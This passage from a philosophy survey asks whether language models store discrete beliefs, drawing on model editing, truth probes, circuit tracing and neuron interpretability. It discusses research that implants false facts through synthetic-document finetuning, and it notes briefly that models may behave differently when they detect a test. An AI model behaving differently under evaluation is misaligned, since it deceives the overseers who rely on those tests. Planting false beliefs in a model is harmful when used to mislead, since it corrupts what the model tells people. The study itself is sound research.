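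Even if they are right, an inner sentence is not necessarily a belief. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find sentence-like representations in the visual system, for instance in how it tracks a moving object whose colour changes. Few people would call these beliefs. The experiments on attitudes matter more, because the information about Ibbonif behaves much as a belief should. It combines with other information according to its logical form, and then affects how people respond.

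### Believing without a stored belief

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people have beliefs whether or not their brains store them as separate items. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he proposed that to believe something is to have, more or less, the dispositions we consider typical of someone who believes it. If Jay believes that Sally will be at the party, he will say so if asked, be surprised to hear that she is in Canada, and tend to stay away if he wants to avoid her. Many different mechanisms could give Jay these dispositions.

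Schwitzgebel's theory resembles Dennett's, but it covers what people feel and think as well as what they do. Unlike Toon, he can say that the sentence about Jay is literally true. The theory also avoids the awkward question of which sentences people store in their heads. If someone goes to the fridge for a beer, it is hard to say whether they have stored "there is beer in the fridge", "there is a bottle of lager on the lower shelf", or both.

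People often have only some of the dispositions typical of a belief. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does. Stich would have asked which of her mental systems contains her real belief, and might have concluded that neither does. Schwitzgebel says that Juliet is in between believing and not believing, and that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she believes.

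Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum criticised this theory in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They argued that beliefs are relations to structured representations in the mind, and that psychologists can discover laws about how people acquire, store and change them. On this view, describing a belief only as a disposition explains little, just as calling sugar soluble explains little about why it dissolves. A description of sugar's molecules explains much more. But a dispositionalist can accept all this and leave psychologists to find out what produces the dispositions. If structured representations produce them, both sides can agree about what is in Jay's head.

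Theories that treat a belief as an item stored in the brain disagree with theories that treat it as a set of dispositions when a person has one without the other. On Stich's assumptions, Mrs. T's brain still contained the sentence about McKinley's assassination, but she had lost most of the dispositions typical of someone who believes it. Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory therefore supports the usual judgment that she no longer had the belief.

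Alice's case is harder for Schwitzgebel. She has all the dispositions of someone with two reasons to go to the office, but perhaps only one of those reasons made her go, and we can't tell which from her dispositions alone. A dispositionalist has to look for the answer in the process that led to her decision, or deny that there is always an answer.

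## 2021–2026: Whether language models store beliefs as separate states

Ramsey, Stich and Garon based their argument on Network A, which stored sixteen statements about animals in 73 weights and biases. Large language models are neural networks with billions of weights, and they can answer questions about almost anything people write about. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Nobody chooses where in the weights a fact is stored. These models are therefore a much better test of the claim behind the 1990 conditional, that networks with widely distributed storage contain no functionally discrete states.

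The test applies to such networks, not to human brains. If a language model has functionally discrete states, distributed storage does not rule them out, and the argument for the conditional fails. Even if it has none, people may still have them, because human memory may work differently.

For a fact to be functionally discrete, a model must be able to gain or lose it without disturbing other facts, and the fact must be able to affect an answer while the others have no effect on it. Researchers have tested the first condition mostly by editing models. They test the second by tracing a model's activity while it produces an answer.

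### What a good edit must do

Model editing means changing a trained network so that it treats one chosen statement differently and the rest as before. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, gave an example about vipers. Suppose a model classifies "A viper is a vertebrate" as false, and someone edits it to say "true". Its other answers should then behave as follows:

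| Statement | After a good edit |
|---|---|
| Vipers are vertebrates | "True", because it means the same |
| A viper has a brain | "True", because it follows |
| A viper is venomous | As before |
| Chile is a country | As before |

A good edit changes the target and what follows from it, and leaves the rest alone. Researchers are therefore not looking for completely isolated states. Egan had made the same allowance for people when she suggested that beliefs come and go in small clusters.

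The models of 2021, which had about 100 million parameters (weights and biases), did poorly. Their answers were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time. If a model accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" but rejects "Vipers are vertebrates", it is hard to say what belief there is to edit. Hase and colleagues also changed many answers one at a time and recorded which others changed. They found many nonsensical connections, and changing some answers affected a large fraction of all the model's answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected this of a network that uses the same weights for everything.

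In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added random noise to the numbers representing the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activity in one place at a time. If this brought the answer back, they inferred that the place mattered for recalling the fact. The most important places were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, and they changed weights in those layers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes how, after an edit of this kind moved the tower to Berlin, the model's output also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

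In the two-weight network, the changes cancelled out for one of the inputs. AlphaEdit, a method by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, uses the same cancellation across millions of weights to protect other facts during an edit. Let W be the weights of one layer, K a large sample of the inputs it receives when the model recalls other facts, and D the change to W. AlphaEdit allows only changes for which DK = 0, so (W + D)K = WK and the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before. In the two-weight network, D is (1, −1) and K is (1, 1), so DK = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

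This confirms on a large scale what Forster and Saidel had argued in 1994, that one stored item can be changed without disturbing others that share its weights. It does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. In 2023 Peter Hase and three colleagues found that tracing a fact to certain layers gave them almost no information about which layer was best to edit. An edit can apparently override a fact stored elsewhere in the network.

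### When nobody knows what should follow

Researchers often cannot say what would count as a successful edit to a language model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems of this and related kinds. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about Beyoncé's latest album from *Renaissance* to *Cowboy Carter*. The model should also raise its count of her studio albums to eight, and it should still say she was born in Texas. It is less clear whether it should change its estimate of how many songs she has written, or its answer about whether she has written a country album.

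Other edits leave too many possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from a third country. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, it has to revise much of the history of the solar system, and nobody knows how. Even the example about vipers is less clear than it looked in 2021. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

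These problems give no reason to doubt that models have separate states, because people face them too. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a rational person should revise their beliefs, and nobody takes this disagreement as evidence that people have no beliefs.

Four of the twelve problems concern the models themselves. A model may imitate different people in different contexts, so an edit might change what it says in one role but not in another. It may also be more like a database, which holds whatever its owners put there and does not keep its contents consistent. Training it on a few sentences may not trigger whatever process it has for revising its answers. A model can also express doubt both in words and in the probabilities it gives to the next token, so an editor has to decide which to change.

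Hase and colleagues built a test with known answers to measure how well edits to a language model carry over to related statements. They trained a model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from the facts in Wikidata, a public database, and calculated the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would assign after each update. The edits changed the model's probabilities for the target statements, but its probabilities for related statements consistently differed from the ideal ones.

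### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model can hold a fact that researchers have put there. They named Dennett and Churchland among their inspirations. They took 24 false facts of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
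- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV league in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They mostly used Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was to state the fact in the model's instructions. The second was to edit the model's weights with AlphaEdit. The third, which they call synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model further on 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another model wrote the documents, which included news articles and textbook pages. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each document, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

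One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how widely the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also pressured the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

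AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often getting one consequence of the fact into the model's answers but missing the others. A prompted model used the fact in its tasks but often gave it up when challenged. After training on the documents, the model used most of the facts widely and defended them, although the obvious errors were more fragile. The researchers also let a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but more reasoning did not reliably weaken the implanted facts.

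The model usually learned the facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more alike, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. For one of the obvious errors, 80% of its open-ended answers agreed with the false fact after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

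So the most precise method produced the shallowest change. A model that repeats an edited sentence but draws few conclusions from it resembles Mrs. T, who could still say that McKinley had been assassinated. The documents produced something much closer to an ordinary belief, but they added more than one proposition, since each set described a whole background story with supporting reasons and consequences. This fits Egan's small clusters better than a list of separate items.

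False facts were also easier to instill when they were more plausible given what the model had already stored. This is not evidence against functional discreteness, because people also accept a false report about golf more readily than a false law of gravity. More strangely, the model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated it. Stich's question about which of two systems contains the belief applies literally here.

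Critics of the 1990 paper had pointed out that a person can learn where their keys are by being told once, whereas a network has to be retrained. Language models have narrowed this gap because they can use a fact as soon as it appears in the prompt. But a standard model retains nothing from the conversation once it ends.

Henry could also forget where the keys were and nothing else. Developers who want a model to forget dangerous information have found such selective forgetting hard to reproduce. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model may still store a fact that it has stopped stating.

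### Reading truth from a network's activity

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the sentence is true. The simplest kind works like one extra unit attached to the model from outside, whose activation is the prediction. Researchers train the probe on sentences they know to be true or false, then test it on others.

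Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with this method in 2023. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then noticed that the test sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report that when they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlates with truth in unnegated sentences, rather than truth itself.

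In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to detect what a language model represents as true without using statements already labelled true or false. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. The probes turned out to be fragile. Many other properties also take opposite values in this way, such as being what most Westerners believe.

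Later work suggests why negation caused so much trouble. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a model may mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained such results with two patterns of activity. One depends only on whether the statement is true, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, each pattern has the strength 1 or −1:

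| Statement | General pattern | Reversing pattern | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the training sentences contain no negations, the two patterns always agree, and a probe may add them together. It will then separate the first pair of sentences perfectly, but not the second. A probe trained on sentences with and without negations can rely on the general pattern alone, which classifies all four correctly. Bürger and colleagues found both patterns in several models, and their probes distinguished true from false statements with about 94% accuracy.

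Slocum and colleagues examined their implanted facts with probes trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. They confirmed that the probes also worked on other collections of simple statements. Except for the most obvious errors, the probes mostly classified facts from the documents as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. But the probes did the same for facts that the researchers had only stated in a prompt, which the model gave up easily. A probe's classification therefore doesn't show how firmly a model will stick to a claim.

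In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may not have rejected even the false facts that the probes detected, since one probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement sounded.

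Probes detect activity that occurs while the model processes a sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that such activity cannot be a belief, because beliefs last. Their Network A had a unit that separated true statements from false ones, but they did not think this gave the network separate beliefs. To support functional discreteness, researchers would have to show how the model uses the activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

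Herrmann and Levinstein include use among four standards for calling a representation belief-like. All four are matters of degree, and the evidence so far supports them unequally:

| Standard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about facts the model should have learned | Good for simple, settled facts |
| Coherence | It respects negation, rephrasing and words such as "and" | Poor in early probes, better for negation since |
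| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Fairly good for simple statements, uncertain beyond them |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Some, mostly from true-or-false questions |

Some of the evidence for use comes from Marks and Tegmark, who altered the activity that seemed to mark a statement as true and found that the model became more likely to call the statement false. This shows that the activity affects what the model says about truth, but not that it affects anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test. A researcher tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher then alters the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false, and checks whether the model recommends the newspaper. If experiments like this worked for many facts,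 they would be strong evidence that particular facts guide what a model does.

### Which fact produced the answer

Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a distributed network's answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came very close to answering that question. They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model produced activity that represents Texas. When the researchers replaced this with activity that represents California, the model answered "Sacramento".

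They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model was thus in much the same position as Clouseau, with two routes to one conclusion, and the researchers could examine what each contributed. It seems reasonable to say that when the answer went through Texas, the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar results from tracing the individual neurons of a Llama model. (In this field "neuron" means a hidden unit.)

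This is the best evidence that one representation in a language model can be active while similar ones are idle. It goes further than Clark's counterfactual test because the researchers followed the process itself, instead of asking only what would have happened without a belief. However, they found a representation of Texas, not of the whole proposition that Dallas is in Texas. That proposition corresponds to the step from the representation of Dallas to that of Texas, and the weights responsible for that step may also be used for other facts.

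Language models are also less tangled than Network A in how they use their units. Every unit involved in Network A's answer about dogs and fur was also involved in its answers about other things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those blocks at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

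Most neurons may be close to idle for a given token while thousands of others still contribute to it. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 models had to keep to stay within the same limit of 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

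### Neurons that people can read

The 1990 conditional applied only to networks with subsymbolic representation, in which individual hidden units do not stand for familiar things. For years, most modern networks seemed to fit this description. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

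Researchers therefore looked for concepts in patterns across many neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one such pattern, which Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active when the input refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages and under different descriptions, or shows a picture of it. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge even when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories. The pattern works much like a symbol for the bridge, although no single neuron does.

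In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons had been readable all along and that researchers had misunderstood them. Cammarata had helped make the case for superposition years earlier. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

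Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two critics of the larger claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because a network could contain many readable neurons even if people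 understood very little of how they work together.

A neuron can be readable without being a symbol for a familiar thing. According to Cammarata, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. This shape is a finer feature than the concept of a cat or a car, and Smolensky described subsymbolic representation in 1988 as using such finer features. Other neurons are closer to symbols, such as one in a language model that responds to the *Titanic*. If such neurons are common, the subsymbolic condition is at least partly false of language models, and the 1990 conditional does not clearly apply to them.

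Another of its conditions, that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition, may still hold, because a neuron for a concept does not by itself store a proposition. For example, a model could have one neuron for Dallas and another for Texas without storing the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

Shone and Dunlap found one neuron that adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is clear, but removing it to erase the fact about the program could also affect the answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could tell what they contributed.

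Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued about networks that store each fact across many shared units, and excluded networks that give each item its own units. Language models therefore lie between the two, because some concepts have their own units but facts depend on many units that are also used for other facts. The hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded might exist now looks more likely for concepts than it did in 1990. For whole propositions, researchers have found parts of such a code but no general way to read or erase individual facts.

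### Tacit knowledge as a middle position

Budding thinks a model can have a kind of knowledge without storing explicit statements. An explicit system might store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and retrieve it when asked. At the other extreme, a system may merely behave as if it followed a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and animals with floppy ears are dogs. It may conform equally well to a rule about the shape of their pupils, and we cannot tell from its correct answers which of these features it uses.

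Budding places tacit knowledge between these, following Martin Davies's 1990 account. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written anywhere in it but describes an inner structure that causes its behaviour. Davies required the same mechanism to operate in every case the rule covers, which he called causal systematicity. He had made the same demand in his argument about the concept of a bachelor, and he thought that neural networks generally failed to meet it.

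Budding argues that language models can meet this standard, and that model editing provides preliminary evidence that some do. If a single change makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and also describe a walk there past the Brandenburg Gate, the same structure probably contributed to both answers. This would fall short of propositional modularity, because the structure might also contribute to answers about other things. But it would be more than Ramsey, Stich and Garon found in Network A, where they saw nothing they could connect with a particular proposition.

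Researchers have to settle fact by fact how much a model knows in this sense, and the newer results are mixed. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others, which suggests either that no single structure produced them all or that the method missed such a structure. Training on the documents about cakes changed a wide range of related answers together, but it could have adjusted a separate mechanism for each. Better evidence would be a small structure that, when altered, changed the oven code, the safety rules and the maintenance estimate together.

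## 2023–2026: Whether to say that language models believe anything

Even if researchers found a single structure behind everything a model does with a fact, philosophers would still disagree about whether the model believes that fact. Some think belief also requires goals, consciousness or a connection with truth. Others think the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief".

### Reasons for caution

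In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warned that the better these systems imitate human language, the more human they will seem. He thought words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse, and advised people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In 2023 he and two colleagues suggested treating a chatbot as if it were playing a role. We can then use beliefs and desires to predict its output, as we do with a character in a play, without supposing that anything really has them.

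This view resembles Toon's fictionalism, but it doesn't treat human beliefs as fictions. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) raises two problems for a stronger version than Shanahan and his colleagues defended, on which models have no mental states at all. The first is that companies design companion chatbots to make users forget that they are dealing with a fiction, so many users will find it hard to stay detached. The second, more serious problem is explaining why we can predict what a chatbot will do. We can predict what a fictional character will do because an author or actor has real beliefs and intentions about the character. If there is nothing like that behind a chatbot, we need another explanation of why the predictions succeed.

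One answer is that the model has absorbed patterns of behaviour from the people who wrote its training text. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than recent assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and use software. A steady character alone is little evidence of belief, since developers train models to have one. But whatever enables a system to keep up a role in new situations must do much of what we think an actor's beliefs do.

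Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a more precise reason for doubt. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. In its first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text, so its inner states are not defective if they misrepresent the world but improve the predictions. On this argument, they are not beliefs. But developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think that this can make truth a standard for the model's inner states. A chatbot may therefore have beliefs even if the model it started from had none.

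This argument may rule out human beliefs too. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and true beliefs were useful only as a means to that. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard even though they serve another end, a model that has learned only to predict text might also have some beliefs.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the more radical view that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words meaning, although readers can still learn from the words. Churchland rejected a similar assumption about meaning when critics said that his thesis would be meaningless if it were true. Whether a speaker's words have meaning is also a separate question from whether the speaker has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically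 without knowing French. That person clearly has beliefs, even if we doubt that the sentences mean anything when they say them.

### Representing the world and acting on it

In an article published in its final form in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act as belief and desire require. They draw conditions for representation from several philosophical theories, including that a system's inner states carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions.

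One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could use probes of the model's activity to determine whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves. When the researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of these moves from the training data, the model did just as well in those games as in the others, so it had evidently learned something about the board rather than memorised games.

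A belief also has to work together with desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have any. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the bug is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because the agent's goals come from its user, it starts each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

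The point about users is weak, because an assistant who books a flight at her employer's request still wants to book it. Missing memory is not decisive either, because developers can add it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a file of observations, plans and goals written in English, and a language model used the relevant lines to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to almost every theory they consider. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience.

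The worry about a patchwork is more serious. A small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to credit the model with a steady goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so the one playing chess today need not share the goals of the one that wrote poems yesterday. Or the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes state things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent evidence that the model is insincere, such as inner activity that stays the same while the answers change, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any inconsistency.

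### Arguments that would also debunk people

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that we can't dismiss the question by saying that a model only predicts the next token, because a low-level explanation need not compete with a psychological one. We can explain why Jay stayed at home by his neurons and also by his belief about Sally. Someone who thinks that token prediction rules out beliefs must either accept that neurons rule them out too or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in machines but not in people.

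Saying that a model predicts tokens also explains very little, because that description fits any output. A system might well have to reason to predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

Grzankowski and colleagues also reply to the argument that models lack mental states because they make odd mistakes. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer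 two, although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

These are good replies, but they show only that some arguments against AI belief fail. Grzankowski and colleagues also offer a positive argument, which treats people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what "belief" means. They compare "belief" to "plant". Biologists say that kelp is not a plant, but our ordinary use of the word still helps to determine which biological group it picks out. A group that left out many things we call plants would be a poor match. Similarly, if ordinary speakers readily say that a chatbot believes something, anyone whose theory of belief excludes chatbots has to explain the exclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that eliminativism about the folk concept might be justified if the debunking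 arguments succeeded completely.

People's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots is weak evidence, however. As Shevlin points out, companies deliberately build chatbots that encourage such attributions. He also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues do not want to rely on ordinary attributions of consciousness, which they think requires more of a system than belief does. But they need an independent account of belief to show that it requires less, and their argument then depends mostly on that account rather than on ordinary attributions. People once called patients "possessed" just as readily, and we do not conclude that "possession" meant whatever illness the patients had.

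### Substitutes for belief

Perhaps we can describe models without first settling what belief is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. But he thinks we need something like them, because it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a model. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the model may represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing which proposition it represents isn't enough either, since a model that represents a war may have war as a goal or merely register that one has begun. His long-term aim is a system for "thought logging", which would record all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time.

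To do this, he proposes "generalised propositional attitudes". They include states that fit no everyday category, and states whose content is not like a sentence, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. They do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

Eliminativists object that propositional attitudes are a primitive framework. Chalmers answers that it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something close to goals and models of the world. The Churchlands could agree with most of this, since they wanted to replace beliefs with maps in the brain, and such maps are generalised attitudes in Chalmers's sense. He therefore keeps much of what they kept, but calls it a refinement of belief rather than a replacement. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on,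 and that disputes about which is really belief are partly verbal.

If a thermostat has attitudes in the new sense, then learning that a language model has them too tells us very little. The interesting questions are which attitudes the model has and how they work together.

In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we converse with as "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-beliefs" and belong to particular conversations. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that he defines quasi-belief the way interpretivists such as Dennett define belief. But Chalmers does not offer this definition as a theory of belief, so someone who rejects Dennett's theory can still use the term.

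Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, has a more demanding substitute. On his own theory, full belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness is at best an in-between case. He therefore introduces "belief\*", which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief\* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if, roughly:

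- it consistently gives that answer when someone asks;
- it often uses the fact when the fact is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies the fact, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know;
- it draws straightforward conclusions from the fact when they matter to what it is writing;
- it keeps these dispositions unless it receives evidence against the fact.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, which element is in a particular position in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then listed the atomic numbers and concluded that the element was cobalt. He thought the model probably had no belief\* on the matter, but that models came close enough to having one about common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

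Schwitzgebel expects people to forget the asterisk. If a robot nurse leaves pills in a drawer, someone moves them, and the robot comes back and asks who took them, everyone will say it thought the pills were there. He predicts that the meaning of "belief" will gradually change to cover such cases, much as the meaning of "atom" changed, and that we will use other words to discuss whether robots are conscious.

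### Believing and accepting

People often act on something they do not believe. A lawyer may proceed in court as if her client were innocent, without believing it. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman called this state "acceptance". Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what a person accepts depends on the practical situation, so outside court the lawyer might refuse to lend the same client money.

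Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot currently distinguish belief from acceptance in a model. A statement that a model only accepts can still influence its output, come up across many subjects and fit reasonably well with other statements, so it may largely meet the standards Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study how a model behaves in many settings, and they suggest varying its training or standing instructions, the prompt, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use.

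Slocum and colleagues' experiments support them, because the probes used there mostly failed to separate the false facts that a model defended when challenged from those it gave up, as we would expect it to give up something it merely accepted. The researchers found this difference by arguing with the model, not by looking inside it. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard 2026) uses probes to look for belief-like representations, so challenging the model in the same way would be a useful check on its findings.

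Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, use another kind of behavioural test. They have models choose between pairs of profiles that differ in several attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the one that best explains its choices. This tests whether models correctly report what drives their choices, a question Nisbett and Wilson had asked about people.

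Behavioural evidence also has limits. A model may act differently when it detects a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Variation between settings is ambiguous because, on some theories, a person's beliefs are fragmented and different fragments are active in different situations. A believer could therefore look much like someone who merely accepts things. Researchers might distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the evidence while keeping the practical stakes fixed, and then doing the reverse. If a model's answers change with the evidence but not with the stakes, it is probably not just accepting what it states.

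### Three mistakes to avoid

The older dispute about human beliefs suggests three possible mistakes about language models, but this comparison is an inference that none of these philosophers has defended.

One mistake is to say that a model believes something when it has nothing like a belief. After some edits with AlphaEdit, for example, a model repeated a false sentence, but its other answers seldom reflected what the sentence implied. Anyone who said the model believed the sentence would expect those answers to reflect its implications, and would often be wrong.

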